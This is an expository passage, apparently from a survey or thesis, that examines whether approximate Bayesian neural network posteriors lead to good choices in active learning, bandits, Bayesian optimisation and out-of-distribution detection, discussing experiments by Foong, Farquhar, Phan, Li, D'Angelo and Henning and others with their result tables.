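In active learning for regression, a common rule is to label the input with the largest predictive variance next, so the choice depends only on how the uncertainty estimates rank the inputs. Suppose the exact predictive standard deviations at three candidate inputs are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.9. Estimates of 0.01, 0.04 and 0.09 are all ten times too small but still select the third input. Estimates of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.45 have about half the total absolute error (0.65 against 1.26) but select the second input.

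An approximation with low fidelity to the exact posterior can therefore make better choices than one with higher fidelity. Over many rounds, a good first ranking is not enough, because the model will keep selecting points from the same region unless its uncertainty at labelled points falls below its uncertainty elsewhere.

Some sequential tasks also depend on the size of the uncertainty. Bayesian optimisation tries to maximise a function using few evaluations, and one common score for a candidate input is its predicted mean plus a multiple of its standard deviation. If one candidate has mean 1.0 and standard deviation 0.1, and another has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.9, adding one standard deviation gives scores of 1.1 and 1.4, so the search tries the second. If a method divides both standard deviations by ten, the scores become 1.01 and 0.59, and the search tries the first instead.

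### The Naval experiment

Foong and colleagues tested whether the errors they had found on small synthetic problems also harm active learning on real data. They used the Naval dataset, which has 11,934 data points on ship propulsion, each with 14 inputs. Each run began with five randomly chosen labelled points. They then labelled the point with the highest predictive variance, retrained the model from scratch, and repeated this 50 times. The BNNs had 50 units in each hidden layer and used the same prior and fixed noise standard deviation of 0.01 as the infinite-width Gaussian process that stood in for exact inference.

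The table gives the root-mean-square error on held-out data, averaged over 20 random seeds. The data are normalised, so a model that always predicted zero would have an error of about 1.

| Inference and choice of points | 1 hidden layer | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, active | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Gaussian process, random | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
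| MFVI, active | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| MFVI, random | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Dropout, active | 0.69 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| Dropout, random | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.47 |

Compared with choosing points at random, active learning cut the Gaussian process's error by a factor of three or more at every depth. With one hidden layer, it tripled dropout's error and made MFVI almost as bad as ignoring the inputs. Active learning did less harm in deeper networks, but partly because their results with random points were worse. Among the approximate methods, only dropout with three layers clearly improved, by about 10%.

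The choice of points may explain this result. Most of the variation in the Naval inputs lies along a single direction, and the points form clusters. Since the inputs are centred on zero, the clusters near the origin lie roughly between the others. The Gaussian process picked points at the corners of every cluster. One-layer MFVI picked none from many clusters, including all those closest to the origin, and oversampled distant ones. After 50 rounds, its predictive uncertainty was still lowest at clusters near the origin that it had never sampled, and highest at distant clusters that it had sampled heavily. This is the behaviour expected of a method that lacks in-between uncertainty, although the theorem about MFVI covers only certain lines through the input space.

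Dropout also missed many clusters, but for a different reason. Its uncertainty didn't fall around labelled points, so the algorithm kept selecting more points near them. It sometimes selected points from clusters near the origin, which is compatible with dropout's convex variance because a convex function's minimum needn't be at the origin.

This is good evidence that poor uncertainty estimates can ruin active learning, but much weaker evidence about how often they do, because Foong and colleagues picked this dataset after seeing active learning with approximate BNNs fail on it. They also used a network of infinite width as the reference, because HMC would have taken too long to converge at each of the 50 steps. Nobody checked whether networks with 50 units per layer have a similar exact predictive distribution on this dataset.

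Each method both chose the points and made predictions from them. Comparing active with random choice within a method keeps the predictor the same, so the rise in one-layer MFVI's error from 0.15 with random choice to 0.94 with active choice must come from the points it chose. Comparisons between methods are harder to interpret because the predictors differ too. With four layers, MFVI had twice the Gaussian process's error even on random points, so even a perfect selection might have helped it little. In their transductive experiments, Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by giving every selector's points to the same predictor, which could also be done here.

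Another reason for caution about the Gaussian process's success is that a simple geometric rule might have chosen points just as well without any posterior. With a fixed prior and noise level, the Gaussian process's variance doesn't depend on the labels, so the inputs alone determined all 50 of its picks. In effect, it spread the labels sensibly over the input space. The experiment didn't test whether a geometric rule could do the same, because its only baseline was random choice.

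### Successes on image data

Approximate methods have also done well at active learning. In *Deep Bayesian Active Learning with Image Data*, Gal, Islam and Ghahramani (2017) trained a small convolutional network with Monte Carlo dropout on MNIST. They started with 20 labelled digits and repeatedly added the ten with the highest scores under an acquisition function. The table gives the number of images each acquisition function needed to reach a given test error, averaged over three runs.

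| Acquisition function | Images for 10% error | Images for 5% error |
|---|---|---|
| Variation ratio | 120 | 295 |
| Mutual information (BALD) | 145 | 335 |
| Entropy | 165 | 355 |
| Mean standard deviation | 230 | 695 |
| Random choice | 255 | 835 |

With the best score, the variation ratio, an expert would have labelled about a third as many images to reach 5% error as with random choice. The order of the scores makes it hard to credit this reduction to accurate epistemic uncertainty. The variation ratio is one minus the highest class probability in the averaged prediction and, like entropy, doesn't separate noise from epistemic uncertainty. Mutual information, which does separate them, came second. The mean standard deviation, which measures only how much the class probabilities vary between dropout passes, was not much better than random choice.

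On clean digits this distinction may matter little, because almost all the remaining uncertainty comes from having few labels. But the variation ratio and entropy need only class probabilities, which any ordinary classifier provides, so Gal and colleagues ran the same scores with an ordinary network. According to *Vendi Information Gain for Active Learning and its Application to Ecology* (2025), which still uses a dropout classifier, their dropout network did better than both the ordinary network and older kernel methods.

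This comparison is one-sided for mutual information, because an ordinary network has a single set of weights, so its mutual information is zero for every image and can't rank them. For the other two scores, averaging many dropout passes could give better class probabilities, which would improve the selection even if the spread of the passes were nothing like the exact posterior's. Neither explanation can be tested without a reference posterior, which the MNIST experiment lacked.

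Ensembles may benefit from the fact that only the ranking matters. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, analysed linear models that fit their training data exactly. The variance across such an ensemble is

$$\alpha^2\,\|P_N x_*\|^2,$$

where $\alpha$ is the scale of the random starting weights and $P_N x_*$ is the part of the new input that lies in directions the training data leave undetermined. Doubling $\alpha$ quadruples every variance, so the size of the uncertainty depends on a setting of the training procedure. Young concludes that disagreement in an ensemble tracks optimisation instead of epistemic uncertainty.

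That criticism is right about the size of the uncertainty estimates but too harsh about how they rank inputs. For noise-free data and independent Gaussian priors of equal variance, the exact posterior variance has the same form as the ensemble's disagreement, with the prior variance in place of $\alpha^2$. The ensemble would then rank every input correctly at any value of $\alpha$. Young also describes a second case, in which one predictor learns to handle many datasets and training leads every member to the same solution. The disagreement then falls to zero while real uncertainty remains, so it can't be used to rank inputs.

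### When exact uncertainty would also choose badly

Active learning can fail even when inference is exact. *BatchBALD* (2019) considers a pool of images with many near-copies of each one. Choosing the images with the highest individual mutual information can fill a batch with copies of the same image and do worse than random choice. This would also happen with an exact posterior. If labelling an image would settle one yes-or-no question about the weights, labelling ten copies would still provide only one bit in total, but scoring them separately counts ten. *BatchBALD* avoids this by scoring the whole batch jointly.

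Information about the weights can also be irrelevant to the predictions that matter. Let $J$ stand for the unknown weights, $Z$ for a label the model could request and $Y_*$ for the outcome it needs to predict. Young shows that the expected fall in epistemic uncertainty about $Y_*$ is

$$I(J;Z\mid D)-I(J;Z\mid Y_*,D).$$

The usual rule maximises only the first term. Suppose the weights contain two independent unknown bits and the target depends only on the first. One candidate label would reveal the second bit, and another would give half a bit of information about the first. Even under exact inference, the usual rule selects the label that reveals the second bit, which does not help predict the target.

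Young gives examples in which a new observation increases epistemic uncertainty on average. These examples require $Z$ and $Y_*$ to remain dependent once $J$ is known. In an ordinary BNN, labels are independent once all the weights are known, so the expression above reduces to $I(Z;Y_*\mid D)$, the information that one label gives about the other, which is never negative.

### Active learning as a test of the posterior

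Farquhar argues that success in active learning is an unreliable test of whether inference has produced a good posterior, because the choice of points also biases training. Active learning labels unusual and difficult points more often than they occur in the pool, so the average loss on the labelled points overstates the average loss on the whole pool. Weighting each labelled point suitably removes this bias.

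In a linear regression with exact inference, these weights greatly reduced the test error. In BNNs trained on unbalanced versions of MNIST and FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing), they made the results slightly worse. On MNIST, they also changed which method looked better. Farquhar compared dropout with a radial BNN, a variant of MFVI whose sampled parameters stay closer to their means. The radial BNN did slightly better in ordinary training, but dropout did clearly better with the weights. On FashionMNIST, the radial BNN did better in both cases.

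Farquhar's explanation is that two biases partly cancel. A flexible network fits its training data better than new data, so its training loss is too low, whereas active learning makes it too high. Removing only one bias can increase the total error. A method could therefore do well at active learning because its choices happen to offset overfitting, whatever the quality of its posterior.

A Bayesian could object that the weights not only remove a bias but also change the likelihood, and therefore the exact posterior that each method is meant to approximate. MacKay pointed out in 1992 that if the model is correct, the exact posterior needs no adjustment for how the inputs were chosen. Farquhar replies that neural networks are rarely correct models. The objection weakens the claim that inference stayed the same while the ranking changed, but the ranking was still sensitive to a training choice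 unrelated to how well either family of distributions can represent a posterior.

Farquhar tentatively suggests active testing instead. In active testing, the model is already trained and stays fixed, and its uncertainty only guides which test points to label to estimate its average loss. The radial network gave more accurate estimates than dropout on both datasets. Farquhar acknowledges that this test may also have faults.

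### Thompson sampling with a small inference error

Thompson sampling bases each action on a random draw from the posterior. In *Thompson Sampling with Approximate Inference*, Phan, Abbasi-Yadkori and Domke (2019) examined what happens if the draws come from an approximation that stays close to the exact posterior at every step. They studied bandit problems, in which each action, or arm, gives random rewards with an unknown mean. Regret is sub-linear if the algorithm's average loss per step shrinks towards zero as it learns, and linear if it keeps losing at a constant rate.

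They measured the inference error with the $\alpha$-divergence between the posterior $P$ and the approximation $Q$:

$$D_\alpha=\frac{1}{\alpha(1-\alpha)}\Big(1-\mathbb{E}_{Q}\big(r^{\alpha}\big)\Big),$$

where $r$ is the density of $P$ divided by the density of $Q$, and the average is over draws from $Q$. As $\alpha$ approaches 0 the divergence becomes $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$, which variational inference minimises, and as $\alpha$ approaches 1 it becomes $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)$. They proved that for any $\alpha$, an error that stays below a small constant can still produce linear regret.

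An approximation can make an algorithm explore too little, even when the inference error looks small and never grows. Suppose arm 1 is the better of two arms, but the prior gives arm 2 a 90% chance of being better, and rewards from arm 2 carry no information about the difference between them. Let the approximation $Q$ be the exact posterior $P$ restricted to the cases in which arm 2 is better. The algorithm then always chooses arm 2, so it gets no information about the difference, and the exact posterior probability that arm 2 is better stays at 90%. The divergence $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$ is therefore $-\log 0.9$, or about 0.105, at every step.

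The opposite failure, exploring too much, can happen whenever $\alpha$ is above zero. Here the approximation moves a little probability from cases where arm 1 is better to cases where arm 2 is better. With $\alpha=1$ and an allowed error of 0.1, it can choose the worse arm at least 9.5% of the time, even after the exact posterior has become almost certain. If the arms' mean rewards differ by 0.1, it then loses at least 95 units of reward over 10,000 steps.

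Phan and colleagues remedy too little exploration by occasionally choosing an arm at random. The probability of doing so must shrink to zero, but slowly enough that every arm gets tried infinitely often, as with a probability of $1/t$ at step $t$. In the example, the random trials of arm 1 gradually show that it is better. Once the exact posterior gives arm 2 only a 1% chance of being better, an approximation that still always chose arm 2 would have a divergence of 4.6, which a bound of 2, for example, would rule out. The theorem guarantees sub-linear regret for any constant bound when $\alpha$ is zero or below. Random exploration can't help an approximation that explores too much, because that approximation still chooses the wrong arm after the exact posterior has concentrated on the better one.

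A simulation with two arms shows that Thompson sampling depends on the size of the uncertainties as well as their ranking. Phan and colleagues kept the exact posterior mean and multiplied every standard deviation by either 0.3 or 4.5. Neither change affects which arm is more uncertain, so a rule that picked the arm with the highest variance would make the same choice from the same posterior. Both changes increased Thompson sampling's regret over 100 steps.

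MFVI was also tested on a problem with 50 correlated arms and 3,000 steps. Forced exploration at a rate of $50/t$, or about 250 random choices in total, lowered its regret. When exact Thompson sampling collected the data instead, MFVI's choices improved a great deal. Much of its poor performance therefore came from the uninformative data it had collected earlier. A comparison with a reference posterior on one fixed dataset would not detect this effect.

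These theorems describe the worst case. They prove that a small divergence isn't enough for good decisions, though Phan and colleagues say that low regret remains possible. *Bayesian Bandit Algorithms with Approximate Inference in Stochastic Linear Bandits* (2024) extends the analysis to rewards that depend linearly on features, with the same caveat that bounding one $\alpha$-divergence is insufficient. For neural networks, even a small divergence isn't guaranteed, since variational inference minimizes $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$ but doesn't keep it below any particular number. The empirical evidence is more encouraging. In the Neural Testbed's bandit problems, methods with better joint predictions tended to have lower regret.

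### Bayesian optimisation

Li, Rudner and Wilson (2023) made the widest comparison of inference methods on a sequential task in *A Study of Bayesian Neural Network Surrogates for Bayesian Optimization*. A surrogate is the model that stands in for a hard-to-evaluate function during the search. They tested HMC, stochastic-gradient HMC, deep ensembles of five networks and the linearised Laplace approximation, all on networks with three hidden layers of 128 units. They also tested the infinite-width BNN and a standard Gaussian process. The problems included six synthetic functions and six practical tasks, such as placing mobile-phone coverage and designing a material to absorb oil spills, with ten trials of each.

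HMC was generally the best inference method for the finite networks. Stochastic-gradient HMC and the Laplace approximation matched it on some problems but never got near the maximum on others. Deep ensembles consistently did poorly on the synthetic functions, often getting stuck at a lower value than the other methods reached.

This pattern fits the idea that more faithful inference helps, but the study doesn't isolate the effect of inference. It tuned the prior variance and noise variance separately for each method, choosing from a small grid based on predictions for held-out points. Stochastic-gradient HMC also used noise that varied with the input, and each ensemble member was trained on only 80% of the data. The methods were therefore often approximating different posteriors, and the study didn't measure how accurate any of the approximations was.

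The ensembles may have failed because they had too few observations at the start. Bayesian optimisation often starts with about ten, and Li and colleagues found that networks trained on so few points end up with similar weights. An ensemble's uncertainty estimate can therefore be lower when it has less data, much as it was in Fellaji and Pennerath's image experiments. With many more function evaluations, the ensembles improved greatly. Ensembles matched HMC comparatively well on CIFAR-10, but each network there had about 41,000 training images, so that result is weak evidence of how they behave with ten points.

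To find out whether a surrogate's results came from its mean or its uncertainty, Li and colleagues also built hybrids that combined one model's mean with another's uncertainty. On problems with few inputs, replacing HMC's mean or uncertainty with the Gaussian process's didn't significantly improve results. On problems with many inputs, the best combination was HMC's mean with the Gaussian process's uncertainty. HMC's success there seems to have come from better predictions of the function, and its uncertainty estimates were a weakness. The hybrids don't explain why HMC beat deep ensembles, however, because none of them combined parts of those two.

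The choice of model often mattered as much as the inference. On a pest-control problem, HMC did worse than the standard Gaussian process at first, but better after a search over 200 network designs. On problems with very many inputs, the infinite-width BNN was the best surrogate and the standard Gaussian process was among the worst. Inference is exact in both of these models, given their settings, so the difference must come from their assumptions about the function.

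In *Promises and Pitfalls of the Linearized Laplace in Bayesian Optimization*, Kristiadi, Immer and colleagues (2023) were more positive about the Laplace approximation. They tested it on two functions of two variables and on a search through 784-pixel images for a particular MNIST digit. The approximation matched or beat a Gaussian process on all three. In the image search it found a close match within a few steps, while the Gaussian process did about as badly as random search. They attribute these results mainly to the accuracy of the trained network, which provides the approximation's mean.

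The two studies disagree partly because they used different networks. Li and colleagues repeated their tests with a smaller network that, like the one in the Laplace study, had two hidden layers of 50 ReLU units. The Laplace approximation did slightly better, especially on the practical tasks, but HMC still outperformed the other approximate methods on many problems.

Kristiadi and colleagues also warn that with ReLU networks, the search can move ever further from the data. Far from the data, the output of such a network keeps rising or falling linearly. The Laplace approximation uses this output as its mean, and its standard deviation also grows linearly, so a score that adds the two can increase without limit. Kristiadi and colleagues recommend setting bounds on the inputs and starting from random points within them.

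This danger comes mainly from the model, so more accurate inference probably wouldn't remove it. Every network drawn from the exact posterior is also a ReLU network, and far from the data each one extrapolates along its own straight line. The spread between those lines grows with distance, so the exact predictive distribution would also draw the search outwards.

### Judging an approximation by expected utility

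Farquhar argues that closeness to the exact posterior isn't the right standard, because there is no single measure of closeness. One could use either direction of the KL divergence, the Wasserstein distance (roughly, how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other) or the largest difference in density, and each could compare weights, functions or predictions. For a posterior with several peaks, the best single Gaussian sits on one peak under one direction of the KL divergence and stretches across all of them under the other. Which of two approximations is closer to the posterior can therefore depend on the measure.

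Farquhar proposes ranking approximations by their expected utility on a stated problem:

$$\mathbb{E}(U)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\text{data},\;\theta\sim q}\left(\int p(\hat y\mid x,\theta)\,L(y,\hat y)\,d\hat y\right).$$

To estimate the utility of an approximate posterior $q$, one takes a real input $x$ and its outcome $y$, draws weights $\theta$ from $q$, draws a prediction $\hat y$ from the network with those weights, and records the loss $L$. The utility is the negative of the average loss. Loss-calibrated inference, which Lacoste-Julien and colleagues proposed in 2011, is a related method that trains the approximate posterior to suit a particular utility. Farquhar uses utility to evaluate approximations however they were trained.

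The formula depends on $q$ only through its averaged prediction at one input, so it can't detect errors in how predictions depend on one another or in how uncertainty splits into noise and epistemic parts. Farquhar therefore also wants tasks that rely on particular features of Bayesian reasoning. Active learning requires a model to identify gaps in what it has learned, and continual learning requires it to update its beliefs as new data arrive. Ideally, such a task would test one property in isolation, which active learning does not do. Farquhar also concedes that it is hard to know how far a result on one problem will carry over to another.

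The bandit results support part of this argument, since decisions can be terrible even when the divergence stays small at every step. But a utility score alone doesn't show whether a failure came from the model or from the inference. In the Naval experiment, Foong and colleagues could blame inference only because they had a reference for the exact predictive, and choices based on it were good.

A ranking by utility also holds only for the chosen utility. Suppose the exact predictive gives a patient a 20% chance of having a disease and an approximation gives 30%. If missing the disease is ten times as harmful as treating a healthy patient, treatment is worthwhile above a probability of about 9%, so both lead to treatment. If missing it is only three times as harmful, the threshold is 25%, and only the approximation leads to treatment. A clinic whose utility stayed fixed could ignore the error,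 but it would have to evaluate the approximation again if its utility changed.

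## Evidence from out-of-distribution detection

The reputation of approximate BNNs also rests partly on out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, which means telling inputs unlike the training data from inputs like it. For example, a good detector would flag a photograph of a shoe given to a digit classifier. According to *probly* (2026), which introduces a software library for uncertainty estimation, this task most often serves as a proxy for the quality of epistemic uncertainty, because a model should be most uncertain about kinds of input it never trained on. That reasoning assumes that the exact predictive distribution would be a good detector, but whether it would be depends heavily on the prior.

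### From an uncertainty score to a detector

A detector computes an uncertainty score for each input and flags the inputs that score above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more unfamiliar inputs but also flags more ordinary ones. To avoid choosing a threshold, researchers usually report the AUROC, the chance that a random unfamiliar input gets a higher score than a random ordinary one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. If three ordinary inputs score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 and two unfamiliar ones score 0.3 and 0.5, the unfamiliar input scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83.

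As in active learning, only the order of the scores matters for the AUROC, so an approximation can do well even if its uncertainty estimates are far too large or too small.

The choice of score matters too. A common score is the classifier's confidence, the highest class probability in its averaged prediction. Low confidence is treated as a sign that an input is unfamiliar, but confidence is also low for familiar inputs that are ambiguous. In *Accelerated Execution of Bayesian Neural Networks using a Single Probabilistic Forward Pass* (2025), total uncertainty was higher than usual for both pictures of clothing and deliberately ambiguous digits. The part due to noise was high for the ambiguous digits, while the mutual information between label and weights was high for the clothing.

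### Why exact inference guarantees nothing

A standard BNN models $p(y\mid x)$, the distribution of the output for a given input, but not $p(x)$, the distribution of the inputs, so Bayes' rule doesn't tie its uncertainty to how familiar an input is. D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, illustrate this with a model that allows only two functions, which differ at every input. Once the data rule out one function, no epistemic uncertainty remains at any input, however far from the training data.

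In linear regression, the exact posterior variance can even be lower away from the data than at the training inputs. Let $f(x)=wx$, with a prior variance of 1 for $w$, a noise variance of 1, and two observations at $x=-5$ and $x=5$. The exact posterior variance of $f(x)$ is $x^2/51$, which is 0.49 at both training inputs and zero at $x=0$, where there are no data. A detector using this variance would rank $x=0$ as the most in-distribution input.

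*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) takes the objection further. As training data accumulate, the posterior concentrates and epistemic uncertainty falls, but unfamiliar inputs still exist. So even a perfect measure of epistemic uncertainty would not solve out-of-distribution detection. Results in *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers* (Raina and Schmah, 2025) fit this argument. With 5,000 training images or fewer, Bayesian scores beat the corresponding non-Bayesian scores on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

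The argument holds for the two-function model but not for every model. Young describes a model where it fails. All the training inputs are at $x=0$, where the labels are fair coin flips, and a hidden bit determines the label at $x=1$. Data at $x=0$ gives no information about that bit, so the uncertainty at $x=1$ stays at one bit however much training data there is. D'Angelo and Henning likewise note that disagreement outside the region of the training data may remain even with unlimited data. Whether it does depends on which functions the prior allows.

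### How the prior shapes uncertainty away from the data

D'Angelo and Henning studied the infinite-width Gaussian process to separate the effect of the prior from errors of inference. Its posterior variance at a new input is the prior variance minus a term for the information gained from the training data. Both depend on the covariance function, or kernel, $k$.

A standard choice outside neural networks is the Gaussian kernel, also called RBF:

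$$k(x,x')=\exp\left(-\frac{\|x-x'\|^2}{2\ell^2}\right).$$

Here the prior variance is 1 everywhere, and the length scale $\ell$ sets how far an observation's influence reaches. With a single training input at distance $r$ and noise variance $\sigma^2$, the posterior variance is $1-e^{-r^2/\ell^2}/(1+\sigma^2)$. It's close to zero at the training input and returns to 1 a few length scales away. With more data, the term subtracted from the prior variance resembles a kernel density estimate, which estimates $p(x)$ by placing a bump on each data point. For this prior, epistemic uncertainty is therefore roughly a constant minus the density of the training inputs, which is what out-of-distribution detection requires.

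Common networks have different kernels. For one hidden layer of ReLU units and $d$ inputs, with the prior variances set to 1 before scaling by width,

$$k(x,x')=1+\frac{\sqrt{s(x,x)\,s(x',x')}}{2\pi}\big(\sin\theta+(\pi-\theta)\cos\theta\big),$$

where $s(x,x')=1+x^{\top}x'/d$ and $\cos\theta=s(x,x')/\sqrt{s(x,x)\,s(x',x')}$. The prior variance now grows with distance from the origin, and the covariance between two inputs depends on the angle $\theta$ as well as on their size.

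The table shows both kernels applied to a problem with one input variable, one observation at $x=3$ and a noise variance of 0.02. The Gaussian kernel has a length scale of 1.

| Test input | Gaussian kernel: prior variance | Gaussian kernel: posterior variance | ReLU kernel: prior variance | ReLU kernel: posterior variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 1 | 1.00 | 6 | 5.79 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.5 | 0.97 |
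| 3 | 1 | 0.02 | 6 | 0.02 |
| 6 | 1 | 1.00 | 19.5 | 1.17 |

The inputs 0 and 6 are equally far from the observation, but under the ReLU kernel the observation removes 94% of the prior variance at 6 and only 35% at 0. Both posteriors are exact, but different inputs count as unfamiliar under each because their priors encode different assumptions about how functions continue beyond the data.

D'Angelo and Henning found the same contrast with 20 training points in two clusters on a plane. Uncertainty followed the clusters closely with the Gaussian kernel and less well with the ReLU kernel. Foong and colleagues found that a ReLU network's exact posterior is more uncertain between two clusters than at them. The two results are compatible because a detector also has to rank inputs in every other direction. On a second dataset of two concentric rings, ReLU networks were not highly uncertain in the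 empty centre or between the rings.

The uncertainty depended on the architecture. Networks with cosine activations have a kernel close to the Gaussian one, and their uncertainty looked much like that kernel's. D'Angelo and Henning also ran HMC on finite networks, collecting 1,000 samples from five chains, and the uncertainty resembled that of infinite-width networks even at moderate widths. In another HMC experiment, a single network fitted the data well under two different priors on its weights, but its uncertainty away from the data was vastly different.

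That last result limits what ordinary test scores can establish about a prior. Izmailov and colleagues compared three families of weight prior on film reviews and found accuracies between 86.3% and 86.9%. *The Time for Sampling Is Now!* (Sommer and Rügamer, 2026) defends simple Gaussian priors on weights partly because BNNs that use them predict well. This evidence supports such priors for inputs like the training data, but two priors that perform equally well on those inputs can lead to completely different predictions on others.

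### Exact inference on images

The Gaussian kernel had an advantage in the planar examples, but not on images. D'Angelo and Henning divided MNIST into five tasks, each distinguishing two digits. They treated the labels as the numbers −1 and 1 to make exact regression possible, and used 1,000 training images per task. The unfamiliar images were either the other eight digits or pictures of clothing from FashionMNIST. The table gives averages over the five tasks.

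| Prior | Test accuracy | AUROC, other digits | AUROC, clothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian kernel, length scale 1 | 99.4% | 0.849 | 0.893 |
| Gaussian kernel, length scale 5 | 99.5% | 0.892 | 0.979 |
| Gaussian kernel, length scale 10 | 99.4% | 0.884 | 0.990 |
| ReLU network | 98.9% | 0.884 | 0.995 |
| Cosine network, weight variance 1 | 98.9% | 0.880 | 0.993 |
| Cosine network, weight variance 100 | 99.0% | 0.895 | 0.973 |

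Inference is exact in every row, so the differences come only from the prior. They are large on clothing, where the share of wrongly ordered pairs ranges from 0.5% to 10.7%. On the other digits, most of the priors perform about equally, and each AUROC has a standard deviation of about 0.06 across tasks.

The Gaussian kernel performs badly here because it compares images by the distance between their pixel values, which is a poor measure of similarity. With a length scale of 1, two images a distance of 5 apart have a covariance of about 0.000004, so a training image at that distance barely reduces the uncertainty at a new picture of the same digit. A longer length scale fixes this but also lowers the uncertainty at unfamiliar images. D'Angelo and Henning found that some unfamiliar images were closer to the training images than some test digits were, so no length scale could separate them all.

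The ReLU network's near-perfect score on clothing isn't good evidence that its uncertainty measures familiarity. Its prior variance grows with the overall brightness of an image, and clothing pictures usually have more bright pixels than digits do, so the network may partly be detecting brightness. When D'Angelo and Henning searched flat slices of image space for the points of lowest uncertainty under this prior, the images they found barely looked like digits. They propose this search as a general check because no collection of unfamiliar test sets can cover everything that isn't training data.

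They also conclude that a high AUROC on out-of-distribution detection can't indicate a good approximation to the exact posterior if nobody knows how well the exact posterior would do on that task. Papers that introduce an inference method often report this AUROC as a sign of quality. But if the exact posterior is a poor detector, a method might score better by departing from it.

### The HMC run on CIFAR-10

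Izmailov and colleagues tested how well their large HMC run on CIFAR-10 detects unfamiliar images, which gives the closest thing to an exact-posterior result for a modern image classifier. The unfamiliar images came from CIFAR-100, which has similar photographs of other classes, and SVHN, which has house numbers.

| Method | AUROC, CIFAR-100 | AUROC, SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| HMC | 0.857 | 0.881 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.853 | 0.853 |
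| ODIN | 0.858 | 0.967 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.882 | 0.991 |

ODIN and the Mahalanobis method are designed specifically to detect out-of-distribution inputs. The Mahalanobis method measures how far the network's internal features for an input are from those typical of the training classes.

HMC's AUROC was about 0.004 higher than the deep ensemble's on CIFAR-100 and nearly 0.03 higher on SVHN. If HMC is close to the exact posterior, replacing the ensemble with exact inference would close about a seventh of the gap to the Mahalanobis detector on CIFAR-100 and about a fifth on SVHN. The rest of the gap would have to come from the model, the choice of score or the features that the Mahalanobis detector uses.

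Even that small gain may not come from a closer match to the exact posterior. HMC was about one percentage point more accurate than the ensemble, and the detection score was the confidence of the averaged prediction, which is not a measure of epistemic uncertainty. A more accurate classifier can be more confident on in-distribution images, and so separate them better from out-of-distribution ones, however much its weight samples disagree. Scoring with mutual information instead might widen or reverse the difference between HMC and the ensemble. Researchers could check this with the published samples.

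The HMC reference is also less reliable here, because the chains often gave different predictions for corrupted photographs and their predictions for house numbers may not have converged either.

### Sampling in a fine-tuned language model

Sommer and Rügamer cite a much larger improvement in their case for sampling. They list an AUROC of 0.95 for stochastic-gradient sampling in the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3, compared with 0.80 for ordinary training. Duffield, Donatella and colleagues (2024) reported these figures in *Scalable Bayesian Learning with posteriors*. They fine-tuned the model's last attention layer, which has 218 million parameters, on science textbooks. They then had the model supply the missing last word of 100 scientific statements, in English and in Samoan translation. The Samoan versions counted as unfamiliar.

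| Fine-tuning | AUROC, total uncertainty | AUROC, epistemic uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.62 | – |
| Ordinary training | 0.80 | – |
| Stochastic-gradient HMC, one chain | 0.85 | 0.17 |
| Stochastic-gradient HMC, ten parallel chains | 0.90 | 0.95 |

The 0.95 comes from ranking inputs by epistemic uncertainty and the 0.80 from ranking them by total uncertainty, because a single trained network has no epistemic score. With total uncertainty used for both, the figures are 0.90 and 0.80. The further rise to 0.95 comes from switching to the epistemic score. This is a real advantage of having several sets of weights, but any ensemble has it too.

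Duffield and colleagues didn't include an ensemble of ten ordinarily fine-tuned networks, which would have separated the effect of sampling from the effect of averaging. By their analysis, parallel chains become a deep ensemble without the injected noise, and that noise is very small when there is a lot of data. Most of the improvement could therefore come from averaging ten networks.

The single chain targets the same posterior as the ten parallel chains, yet its epistemic score gave an AUROC of 0.17, meaning that an English statement scored higher than a Samoan one in 83% of pairs. At least one of the two samplers must therefore be far from the exact posterior on this measure, but the experiment has no reference to show which. Duffield and colleagues suggest that the single chain stayed near one peak, where its samples were too similar. That would explain why its epistemic scores were small,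 but uninformative scores would give an AUROC near 0.5, so something else must have reversed the order.

The task was also easy, because the fine-tuned models predicted the missing words much worse in Samoan, where their loss was about 10, than in English, where it was between 4 and 5. Success on this task is weak evidence of success on text that differs more subtly from the training data.

### Changing the prior or the approximation separately

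Few tests change only one part of the procedure. *Prior Predictive Matching for Bayesian LoRA* (2026) comes close to changing only the prior. LoRA fine-tunes a language model by training small matrices added to its existing weights. The study set the prior variance in three ways and used a linearised posterior approximation throughout. It used three sentiment tasks, with news articles as the unfamiliar text. The study's own method, which matches prior predictions, had an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.81. It beat a prior chosen to maximise the marginal likelihood in all 34 runs, and a prior chosen on validation data in 30 of them.

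The ranking changed when news was the in-distribution text. Choosing the prior with validation data then worked slightly better, and choosing it by maximising the evidence did much worse with few training examples but best of all with 4,096. These results extend D'Angelo and Henning's point to large pretrained models. They don't measure how closely the approximation matches the exact posterior, because changing the prior also changes the exact posterior.

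Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues (2025), in *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles*, instead changed the approximation while starting from the same trained networks. They replaced each network in a deep ensemble with a distribution around its trained weights, using SWAG, a Laplace approximation for the last layer, or a more flexible refinement of that Laplace approximation. In theory this should bring the ensemble closer to the posterior by adding the missing spread around each of the posterior's peaks.

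Detection improved, but for ensembles of 10 or 20 networks the improvement was very small and came with worse predictions on ordinary data. The best method also varied with the dataset and the network. On a molecular dataset, an ensemble of averaged weights detected unfamiliar molecules better than the SWAG ensemble, which adds spread around those same averages. The added spread therefore can't explain SWAG's advantage over the plain ensemble on this dataset.

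This is the nearest available test of whether better inference improves detection, but Jordahn and colleagues didn't measure how closely any version matched the exact posterior. They also tuned the Laplace priors and SWAG's learning rate for predictive performance, and the Laplace versions ignore uncertainty in every layer but the last. The small gains could mean that a closer match to the exact posterior matters little here, or that the additions hardly improved the match.

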